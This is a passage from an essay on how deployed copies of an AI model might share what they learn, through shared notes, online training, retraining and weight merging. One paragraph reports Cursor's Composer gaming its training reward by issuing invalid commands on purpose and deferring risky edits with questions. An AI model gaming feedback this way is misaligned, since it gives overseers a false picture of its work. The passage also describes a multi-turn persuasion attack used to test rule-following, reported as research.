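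Strict checking of new lessons can also block useful revisions. In the 27 runs, agents came back 17 times to a task family that already had an instruction, and the strict test never accepted a replacement. A looser test accepted 287 instructions, 11 of which immediately lowered the score, but the agents still finished at 0.953. Revising notes therefore helped, and a few bad notes were tolerable as long as each applied only to its own family. When every task shared one instruction, the looser test did worse than the strict one. These results all come from one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.909 without learning and 0.914 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

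### What it costs to read everything

Suppose that N copies each write k notes a day, that a note is L tokens long, and that every copy reads every note once. Each copy then reads NkL tokens, and the group reads

$$N \times NkL = N^2kL$$

If every copy reads every note, total reading grows with the square of the number of copies, because each extra copy both writes notes and reads everyone else's. If a thousand copies each write one 200-token note a day, each copy reads 200,000 tokens a day and the group reads 200 million. With ten thousand copies, each reads two million tokens a day, enough to fill the largest contexts, and the group reads 20 billion.

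If each copy instead retrieves three notes, it reads 600 tokens regardless of group size, and total reading grows only in proportion to the number of copies. But the notes then help a copy only if it retrieves the relevant ones.

A note is worth reading if the chance that it applies, multiplied by the tokens it would save, is more than the tokens it takes to read. If the furniture firm's note is 200 tokens long and would save 200,000 tokens of failed queries, it is worth reading when the chance of needing it is more than one in 1,000. But an agent that rereads it at each of 50 steps uses 10,000 tokens, so the chance has to be more than one in 20. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, so the threshold is between the two.

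Philip and colleagues measured how much sharing lowers performance in practice. They shuffled the 301 problems from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark together with 97 bank jobs of the kind that Tablan and colleagues used. Before the agent starts each problem, a router model reads the problem and short descriptions of the existing groups of past experience. It then assigns the problem to a group or starts a new one. For each new group, it picks one of five memory systems. Software adds the group's memory to the agent's context, so the agent needs no changes. The table gives the results for Opus 5. The maximum reward is 1, and a reward of 0 on the benchmark's problems equals what an older model earned without memory.

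| What the agent could read | Average reward | Cost of 398 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier problems | 0.18 | $162 |
| One shared history of up to 100,000 tokens | 0.17 | $914 |
| The history of the router's chosen group | 0.34 | $425 |
| Any of the five memory systems, through the router | 0.40 | $317 |

Keeping one history shared across kinds of problem cost more than five times as much as using no memory and did not improve results. Asawa and colleagues had found that full history worked best, but they had kept each kind of problem separate. Philip and colleagues also removed agents' ability to look up later fixes in the bug-fixing task, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The shared history added $1.89 to the cost of each problem, and the full routing system added $0.39. For a thousand copies that each solve ten problems a day, the added cost would be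 about $18,900 a day with the shared history and $3,900 with the routing system.

Good notes can also save more tokens than they add. On the test scenes, Astra wasted fewer attempts with its notes, so it used 2.76 million tokens per success, compared with 8.12 million without them.

The router made mistakes even with only seven kinds of problem. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, it split the 97 bank jobs into 86 groups, so hardly any job could benefit from experience on another. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it put all three poker opponents in one group in three runs out of five. In a firm with hundreds of kinds of work, the router would have many more chances to go wrong.

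### Notes that disagree or go out of date

Philip and colleagues ran their problems one at a time, so no agent read a note while another was changing it. They list simultaneous updates and out-of-date reads among the conditions still to test, and a thousand copies working at once would constantly produce both.

In Spark, if an instance finds that a verified note gives a different action for what looks like the same situation, it must write one combined note with a condition that a later reader can observe. At the furniture firm, one copy may have written that "region" means sales region and another that it means warehouse code. If each is right about one of the tables, the combined note would be "in the older table, region means warehouse code; in the newer one, it means sales region". No such condition can reconcile the two bed-frame notes, one of which says New York demand is flat and the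 other that it is growing by 16% a year, so somebody has to go back to the sales records. It helps if notes include their evidence. Astra's notes list earlier attempts beside each lesson, and Astra is instructed to treat the notes as hypotheses and check them against what it sees.

Out-of-date notes are harder to catch because they were once right. For example, a note might recommend the old price column in Asawa and colleagues' database. If a thousand copies rely on that note and each starts ten sessions a day, up to 10,000 sessions will use wrong prices if nobody notices the error for a day. A single copy with the same private note would have affected ten sessions. A false note planted on purpose would spread just as fast.

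Corrections spread as fast as errors, though. Once a copy or an employee fixes the note, every session that starts afterwards gets the right column. The firm can also read its notes, see who wrote them and delete the bad ones, but it has no comparably simple way to find and remove one false belief from a model's weights.

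## Training the weights on deployment experience

A copy has to reread a note in every session, and can act on it only as well as its existing abilities allow. Training the weights on the copies' experience avoids both limits, because every later session starts with the lesson built in. Developers can update a model every few hours while people are using it, which is called online training, or they can save up the experience and train the next release on it. Either way, they have to change weights that already hold the model's other abilities.

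### How new training damages old abilities

Suppose the furniture firm trains a tiny network with two weights to predict delivery times:

$$\text{days} = w_1 + w_2 z$$

Here z is 1 for an oversized order, such as a bed frame, and 0 for any other order. Both weights start at zero. The firm first trains the network on ordinary orders, which take one day, so w₁ rises to 1. It then trains the network only on oversized orders, which take three days. At first the network predicts one day for these, two days too few. Both weights affect this prediction equally, so training raises them equally, to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now predicts oversized orders correctly, but it predicts two days for an ordinary order, which it used to get right.

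Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have been right for every order, but nothing in the second round of training pointed to them. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that a large network usually has many settings of its weights that do a task equally well. A setting that does the new task is therefore likely to exist close to the old one, but it is difficult to steer the training towards it.

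### Protecting what a network already knows

The oldest defence is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the firm trains its network on ordinary and oversized orders together, the weights settle at 1 and 2. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add that modern language models go through several rounds of different kinds of training, which makes it increasingly hard to decide what to replay.

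A second defence lets training change a weight freely only if the old tasks did not depend on it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call their version elastic weight consolidation. When the network moves from task A to task B, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. In the second, a_i is the value weight i had after task A, F_i estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on weights that matter more to task A. In the delivery network, ordinary orders depend only on w₁, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. Training then leaves w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ to 2, which is correct for both kinds of order. If F₂ were also 1 and λ were 1, the network would predict 2.3 days for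 oversized orders and 1.7 for ordinary ones, both of which are wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on ten Atari video games that a network learned one after another. They scored each game from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better. Without the penalty, the total over ten games stayed below 1, because learning each new game erased the network's skill at the last. With the penalty, the network learned several games. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks and that other researchers have questioned whether the penalty suits longer sequences.

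The third defence is to update very few weights. Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each word the model processes uses only a few of them. For each batch of new text, they trained only the slots that the batch used heavily but general text rarely used. In the delivery network, this would mean training w₂ and leaving w₁ alone. The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and then tested it on a different set of questions, Natural Questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training on all the weights and by 11% after training on the selected slots, although it learned the new facts equally well with both methods.

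That model was small, with 1.3 billion weights, and its developers had built in the memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding such layers to existing models, again with little forgetting. Training all the weights instead severely damaged the models' ability to do school mathematics. Both studies taught models facts, which may be easier to confine to a few slots than a skill that the model uses in everything it does.

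Protecting old knowledge can also prevent learning. If the furniture firm changes its carrier and ordinary orders start to take two days, a spring with λ = 3 holds the prediction at 1.25 days however long the training lasts. Long training alone can make a network lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, as Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. Most of the language model experiments described below involve a few dozen to a hundred tasks, which is probably too few to show whether a model that trained on its work for years would have the same problem.

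### Turning a note into weights

Several methods published in 2026 use a copy that has read a note to train one that has not. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) calls its method self-distillation fine-tuning. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour, and here both are copies of the same model.

1. The student, a copy without the note, answers a question in its own words.
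2. At each word, the teacher, a copy with a worked example in its context, works out how likely it would have been to write each possible next word.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

At the furniture firm, a teacher that has read about the older table might give a 95% probability to "warehouse" after the words "region means", while the student gives it 5%. Training raises the student's figure. The two copies already agree on most other words, so training changes little there. Ordinary fine-tuning instead pushes the model towards every word of a text that somebody else wrote, even where its own wording would have worked as well. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that ordinary fine-tuning overwrites old solutions that conflict with the new text, while self-distillation leaves them in place.

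In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation taught new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply the idea to a model's own mistakes. In their method, SDPO, the teacher reads feedback on a failed attempt. On a programming benchmark, SDPO balanced learning the new task and keeping old abilities better than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and trains it to favor the attempts that earned above-average rewards.

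These methods look well suited to a group of copies, since one copy could write a discovery in a note, which could then be used to train the weights they all share. But the teacher can pass on only what it can do after reading the note. If notes can't convey an editor's taste, a student that learns from a copy that has read them won't acquire it either. Learning from rewards doesn't have this limit, because it reinforces whatever worked, whether or not anyone could describe it.

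No method does well at every kind of learning. Researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight methods on one small model in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They first trained it in turn on using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology. Only self-distillation left the model at least as good at all three as it was before training. They then taught it facts that had changed on Wikipedia from one month to the next. Self-distillation lowered its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, while GRPO improved its knowledge of the changed facts without this damage. In a third test, the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall. GRPO made it worse, because share prices are so noisy that the training often rewarded the wrong reasoning. Self-distillation raised its accuracy on future years to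 about 62%.

That study used a modified version of self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so the original may not have the same trouble with changed facts. Even so, copies at a real firm would face all these situations at once. The price list changes every month, the sales method should improve steadily, and some of the feedback reflects luck.

### Weight updates against a longer context

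In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that training the weights during use did much better than adding examples to the context. Their system sits between an agent and the model. It saves each conversation and its outcome in a buffer, trains on random samples while the model keeps working, and loads the new weights without a restart. It changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's frozen weights.

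They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The model had to follow a set of complicated rules while a second model tried, over several messages, to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. The defender faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. In the table, "unseen scenarios" are groups that came later than anything the model had trained on. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the model's best score on an earlier group to its final score on that group.

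| Method | Rules kept, unseen scenarios | Forgetting | Rules kept, all scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The first column is the better guide to what the model learned that would help a copy in a new situation, because the model had trained on most of the scenarios in the last column. SDPO scored more than twice as high as in-context learning in the first column, and three times as high in the last, which is the result Fallah and colleagues emphasise. The system learned more from each conversation by keeping it in the buffer for many updates. With another training method, REINFORCE++, performance improved as conversations were kept for up to 25 updates, but collapsed when they were kept longer,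 because by then the model had changed too much since producing them.

A larger comparison in November found nearly the opposite. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-billion-weight model 109 tasks in four settings, in five different orders. The tasks in each setting shared something, such as a code repository or database. The researchers scored the model on each task before it learned anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The table gives success rates. "Context" means the model could read transcripts of its earlier successes, which were added until a fixed allowance was full.

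| Setting | No adaptation | Context | GRPO | SDPO | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a code repository | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 16.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files with apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 44.8% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 27.8% | 36.3% |
| **Average** | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 27.1% | 51.6% |

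SDPO, which won easily in CLaaS, did worse on average than no adaptation. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested different abilities. An agent that works in one repository needs to know where things are, which it can read in a transcript. In CLaaS, the agent needed to behave differently under pressure from a persuasive attacker, and transcripts of past attacks did not help. In-context learning finished slightly below the untrained model there, so Fallah and colleagues may also have been comparing their system with a weak baseline.

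Mirtaheri and colleagues' analysis of the agents' behavior shows that training can correct a problem caused by relying on a written record. Agents with transcripts in their context saved time by not looking up things they had already found, but they also skipped checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted queries without running them first. Adding GRPO training restored the checks, because attempts that included them tended to earn more reward, and the agents still reused what they knew. The combination beat context alone by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

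Each GRPO update drew on 16 simultaneous attempts at a task by copies with the same weights, so the study is also a small demonstration of copies pooling their experience through training. But a firm rarely wants 16 copies to answer the same customer. Fallah and colleagues left GRPO out because a situation in real use usually happens only once.

Another way to update weights during use is to train the model on whatever it is reading. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model compresses a long document into its weights by training to predict each next word. Its developers also train it beforehand to learn well in this way. Its processing time per word doesn't grow with the length of the text, so it is 2.7 times as fast as a standard model on 128,000 tokens. This could let one instance work for much longer before it loses track. Other copies benefit only if somebody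 saves the changed weights and gives them to those copies. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, counts such methods as continual learning only when what the model absorbs accumulates and affects its later behaviour.

### A product that learns from its users

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains models on live use. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turned these decisions into training. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, making it earns on average

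$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above a quarter. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. The version that came out of this process made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so most of the improvement came from the model's learning when to stay quiet. It would be hard to write that down as a note, because it depends on thousands of small cues in the code.

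In March 2026, the company applied the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions and adjusts all the weights. In a test that split users between the old and new versions, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These are the company's own figures, and the gains are modest. But contrary to what the argument says about deployed copies, what many thousands of Composer instances experience in the morning can change the weights of all of them by the evening. A five-hour cycle is fairly close to the hourly synchronisation that Bostrom imagined for a billion copies of one program.

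But Composer's copies share only general information about what programmers want. Training averaged over billions of tokens won't teach the model how one customer's billing system works. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

### Why most providers keep the weights fixed

Cursor reports that Composer learned to exploit the feedback it was trained on. The company at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The number of edits fell steeply until the company changed the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make this cheating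 easier to catch than simulated users do, because real users complain. The provider still has to check for it every few hours.

Honest feedback is also noisy. Suppose that half of an agent's edits survive and that a new version raises this by a relative 2.28%, to 51.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company has to compare about 30,000 edits from each version. Cursor can collect that many quickly, but a firm whose agents make 100 edits a day would need about 300 days for each version. Live training on users' reactions therefore suits a provider that pools feedback from many customers much better than it suits a single customer with a private model.

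Each new version also needs testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, rather than the computing power required. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one particular set of weights. At one version every five hours, a provider would release about 1,750 a year. Cursor runs its own tests on every version before release, which may be enough for a coding assistant but is much less likely to be enough for a model that could help someone attack a computer network. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that once models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

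The remaining reason is that giving each user separate weights would require more memory reads and storage. When a provider serves many people from one set of weights, its chips can read the set from memory once and apply it to, say, 100 requests in a single batch. If every request needed its own weights, the chips would have to read 100 sets to do the same work. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes a terabyte of storage, so separate versions for 1,000 customers would take a thousand terabytes.

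Adapters solve part of this problem. In the common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the frozen weights stay as they are and training changes only a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

W is one of the model's large tables of weights. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. The correction is made from two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 32) and A (32 by 4,096), which together hold only about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. At that rate, the 1,000 customers would need about 17 terabytes in total, including the shared model. A provider can still run their requests together on the shared part. According to Transformer, Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models in this way.

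Small corrections can hold only a limited amount, however, and Transformer doubts that they can hold a large change in skill. They don't prevent forgetting either. When Lin and colleagues taught their trivia facts through adapters, the score on other questions still fell by 71%. A private adapter also doesn't help other customers' copies, so a provider that wanted every customer to benefit would need to train one shared adapter or find a way to combine the separate ones.

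### Retraining between releases

People who expect a lot from copying can reply that laboratories don't need live updates, because they can train each new model on what the last one did. This would pool the experience of every copy and give developers months to remove bad data and test the result.

The learning curve of a thousand copies partly supports this objection. In that example, a copy's first task costs 1, every doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%, and each copy does 100 tasks. If the copies learn nothing between releases, but the developer trains a new version on all their work after every ten tasks per copy, the first ten tasks cost 1 each, the next ten cost about 0.05 each, and the average over all 100 is 0.13. That is nearly three times the 0.045 average for copies that pool their experience after every task, but below the 0.33 average for copies that each learn alone.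 If the developer retrains only once, after 50 tasks, the average is 0.52, and the firm would have done better with copies that learned on the job and shared nothing. The objection is therefore stronger when new versions arrive quickly relative to the pace of the work.

A lesson can wait twice before it reaches other copies. It first has to wait for the next training cutoff, the date after which the developer adds no more data. Then it has to wait while the developer trains, tests and releases the model. If cutoffs are T months apart and the release comes G months after the cutoff, the average delay is

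$$D = \frac{T}{2} + G$$

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers released a new model every few months. Releases have since come faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about two months apart in the summer and autumn of 2026. If every such release had a new cutoff and the gap G were three months, the average lesson would take four months to reach a released model. If cutoffs were four months apart and the gap were nine months, it would take 11 months. These gaps are assumptions. The first case is probably too optimistic, since a developer can release several versions that share most of their training data. But a developer can shorten the delay by adding recent examples late in training.

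The delay matters more when knowledge goes out of date. If what copies learn has a half-life of $h$ months, the share still true when it arrives, after a delay of $D$ months, is $2^{-D/h}$.

| How experience reaches the weights | Average delay | Still true, if half goes out of date every six months | Still true, if half goes out of date every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live training | 10 hours | over 99% | 99% |
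| Frequent releases, short gap | 4 months | 63% | 6% |
| Slower releases, long gap | 11 months | 28% | 0.05% |

Good programming habits stay useful for years, so they keep almost all their value by the time retraining passes them on. Knowledge of a software project's current state, a price list or a new method of attack goes out of date sooner, so it loses more of its value before retraining.

The objection also assumes that laboratories train on a lot of deployment data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most laboratories trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, and presented Cursor's use of live data as unusual. They were describing their own company's advantage, and other developers may have changed their practice since. Experience can also reach a new model indirectly. Later models can train on published code that copies wrote, and researchers who notice a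 model repeating a mistake can write training tasks to correct it.

### What a new release leaves out

A provider can train only on data that its customers let it use. A hospital is unlikely to share its agents' records to train a model that its competitors will also use, even with the names removed, because a model can sometimes reproduce what it trained on. The furniture firm might not want a rival's copies to reveal which of its customers pay late. So the copies that handle the most sensitive information could contribute the least to training, even though their work may teach the most about that kind of job.

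Even when customers agree, some of what their copies learn is true only for them. Suppose that ordinary orders take one day at the furniture firm and three days at its rival. If the provider trains the two-weight network on both firms' records, it will predict two days for both and be wrong every time. A large model could learn to tell the firms apart if its training examples included their names or habits, but it would then carry each firm's details into every other customer's sessions. Such facts are better kept in a note or a private adapter, and the provider's next release will do little to improve the copies' knowledge of them.

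A large group of copies should have the greatest advantage in learning rare lessons, since a thousand copies will encounter a one-in-a-thousand problem about as often as a single copy encounters an everyday one. Suppose a provider runs a million sessions a day, and one session in ten million reveals a data-destroying fault in a widely used program. In four months, 12 sessions out of 120 million will have encountered the fault. If training gives each session equal weight, those 12 will hardly change the model. Lin and colleagues had to fill a whole batch with paraphrases of a single fact to teach it. A developer could do the same with the 12 sessions, but only if somebody first noticed that they mattered. By contrast, a copy that wrote the lesson in a shared store could warn the others after the first loss.

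## Merging the weights of copies that have learned different things

Training one set of weights on every copy's experience requires collecting that experience in one place. Weight merging avoids this by having each copy train its own weights on what it has seen, then combining the resulting weights arithmetically into a single model. One of the best-known arguments that digital minds will learn faster than people relies on this possibility.

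### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton thinks a person's knowledge depends on the connections in their particular brain, so a teacher can't transfer it directly and pupils have to learn to imitate what the teacher says and does. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he calls education "a slow and painful process". Identical digital agents can share knowledge faster, because thousands of them can each study a different dataset and then average their weights.

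In the interview clip *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. According to the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026), he estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. At that rate, a trillion bits is ten billion sentences, which would take one person about 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds. *Hinton*, a summary of one of his lectures, describes 10,000 copies that each take a different course and afterwards know all 10,000.

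The argument assumes that the copies have the same architecture (the same arrangement of units and connections) and closely matched weights. Artdog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!*, a report of one of his talks, mentions that both programs must be the same. Averaging makes sense only if each weight does the same job in every copy. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same skill but store it in different places, so their average may not have the skill at all.

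The trillion bits also measure the size of the message, which can be far larger than the amount of new information it carries. If a copy's day of work fills 200,000 tokens, the record is less than a megabyte of text. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, over a million times as much. The copy's new weights depend only on its old weights, the record of its day and the training procedure, including any random choices. Anyone who has the old weights could repeat the training from the record, so the terabyte contains no more information about that day than the megabyte does. Exchanging weights saves the copies from having to repeat one another's training. Hinton's comparison with people still holds in this respect, because people can't learn a skill from a teacher without practicing it themselves.

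### Averaging while the copies train

Hinton's copies already exist inside every large training run. A gradient lists, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. In the standard method, K copies each read a different batch of data, work out a gradient g, and then all make the same change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

Here η sets the size of the step. If the batches are equally large, the average of their gradients equals the gradient for the combined batch, so the K copies learn what one copy would have learned by training on the combined batch. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes this as the default way to train large language models. The copies have to communicate after every step, though, and one slow or broken machine holds up the rest.

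Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017, lets the copies train separately for many steps. Copy k trains on its own $n_k$ examples and ends with weights $w_k$. A central computer then combines them in proportion to the number of examples:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where n is the total. If one copy trained on 300 orders and moved a weight to 0.2, and another trained on 100 orders and moved it to 0.6, the merged value is 0.3. The records themselves never leave the place where the copy works, which would suit the hospital that won't hand over its agents' records, although trained weights can still give away some of what they learned from.

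DiLoCo, which *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training* describes as a generalisation of federated averaging, applies the same idea to language models. M learners start from the same weights, train separately for H steps, and then pool the average of their changes:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

Subtracting Δ from the starting weights would give the plain average of the learners' weights. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as one large gradient and adds momentum, so changes that recur in the same direction build up over successive rounds. This produces a much better model than plain averaging does. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training*, a Google paper, reports training models of 4 and 10 billion weights this way, with better results than the standard method and less than a hundredth as much data exchanged between learners.

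*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a more recent version in which the learners don't wait for one another. The method divides a model into 24 fragments, and a central synchroniser merges each fragment once every 24 steps, using whichever learners have sent their updates. With eight learners and a model of 5 billion weights, it averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, versus 58% with the standard method.

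The synchroniser resembles Patel's central model that reabsorbs its copies, but the learners are much more alike than employees would be. They all train on slices of the same mixture of data, and each replaces its version of a fragment with the merged one whenever it arrives, so none has time to specialise. DiLoCo is good evidence that copies can be merged when they learn the same kind of thing and merge often. If one copy spent three months at a bank and another spent them at a furniture firm, the two would differ much more.

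### Two copies with opposite lessons

Suppose that a single weight w decides what a model does with rows that have a negative price. At 1 it leaves them out, at −1 it includes them, and near 0 it guesses. At the furniture firm a negative price marks a cancelled order, so training moves w from 0 to 1. The firm's rival uses negative prices for refunds, which belong in the total, so training moves its copy's w from 0 to −1. The average is

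$$\frac{1 + (-1)}{2} = 0$$

and the merged model guesses at both firms. Each copy had learned its own firm's rule perfectly, and merging put both back where they started.

Task arithmetic, a method from 2023, adds changes instead of averaging weights. The difference between a trained copy and the model it started from is its task vector, and the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_k (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

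When λ is one over the number of copies, the merged weights are the plain average of the copies' weights. A larger λ keeps more of each copy's change. But the two task vectors in the example, 1 and −1, sum to zero, so no value of λ recovers what either copy learned.

The result is better if the model can tell the firms apart. Let its decision be

$$w_1 + w_2 z$$

where z is 1 at the furniture firm and −1 at its rival. Both weights start at 0, and the decision should come to 1 at the first firm and −1 at the second. Training moves both weights by equal amounts, so the first copy ends at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.5, and the second at w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 0.5. Averaging gives 0 and 0.5, so the decisions are 0.5 and −0.5, which lean the right way but only half as strongly as they should. Adding the task vectors with λ = 1 gives 0 and 1, and the merged model is right at both firms.

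Adding works here because neither copy's change affects the other firm's decision. If the rival's copy received the first copy's change, the change to w₁ would raise its decision by 0.5 and the change to w₂ would lower it by 0.5, so the two would cancel. Such changes are orthogonal, meaning that they point in perpendicular directions. Two weights have room for only two such directions, so a third firm's change would overlap with at least one of the others. A real model has room for far more, but that room also has to hold everything the model learned before release.

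### How much survives as more versions merge

The simplest merge, the model soup of 2022, averages the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Task arithmetic, which followed a year later, adds up the weight changes from each fine-tuning, called task vectors. More recent methods try to make these vectors orthogonal before adding them. *Data-Aware Model Merging in the Essential Subspace for Multi-Task Knowledge Aggregation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) runs a few dozen examples through each specialist model to find the directions in which training changed its output most. It discards the changes in other directions, rotates the remaining ones so that the specialists overlap as little as possible, and adds the results. The table shows average accuracy for one image-recognition model, with each specialist trained on a different recognition task.

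| | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Separate specialists | 92.8% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Model soup | 66.3% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Li and colleagues' merge | 88.6% | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| The same, with a small extra module for each task | 92.1% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The model soup keeps 40% of the specialists' gains over the starting model with eight tasks and 14% with 20. Li and colleagues' merge keeps 91% and 74%. The tasks differ between the two settings, so the decline is not purely due to the number of tasks, but every method, old or new, loses more of the specialists' gains at 20 tasks than at eight. Larger models can probably hold more merged tasks, since a bigger image model kept 86% of the gain at 20 tasks.

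Li and colleagues also merged five versions of the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained in a different subject: instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions, coding or safety. The starting model averaged 25.7 across the five subjects, and the specialists, each tested on its own subject, averaged 48.5. The model soup scored 33.3, task arithmetic 42.1 and the new merge 45.4, so the new merge kept 86% of the gain from specialist training.

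Nobody has shown that merging would work for a thousand copies. Li and colleagues' method divides the directions equally among the tasks. In a table of weights 4,096 wide, eight tasks get 512 directions each, while a thousand copies would get about four each. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, tested two methods that search for good blends of adapters. With one of them, the score on a set of mathematics problems was 11.8 with two merged adapters, 15.8 with four and 15.4 with ten. Across the tasks they tried, gains generally levelled off after four to six adapters. Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, attribute the diminishing returns to "rank collapse", in which the merged changes occupy fewer independent directions. Their remedy improves merges of up to 20 image models by more than 10%.

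Wang and colleagues derive their ceiling from the same formula that limits how much a firm gains by averaging correlated forecasts. An adapter adds less the more it resembles those already in the merge, and on physics questions they found that merging specialists from different fields worked better than merging those from the same field. The firms with opposite rules for negative prices have the reverse problem, because their copies learned opposite things and the changes cancel. Merging works best on copies that have learned about different subjects, which a firm can arrange by giving them different jobs.

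Long experience may also make copies harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that image specialists trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 88.4% for those trained for 256 steps. Yet with three common merging methods, the less trained specialists produced merged models that were about 3% more accurate. Language models showed the same pattern. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) also reports that simple averaging deteriorates sharply when specialists overtrain, but that methods which discard part of each specialist's change worked best on specialists trained well past their own peak. The two results are hard to reconcile because two of the three methods in the 2025 study also discard part of the change, though the studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions of overtraining.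 If the earlier result holds for deployed copies, the copies that have learned the most would merge worst.

### Merged specialists against one model trained on everything

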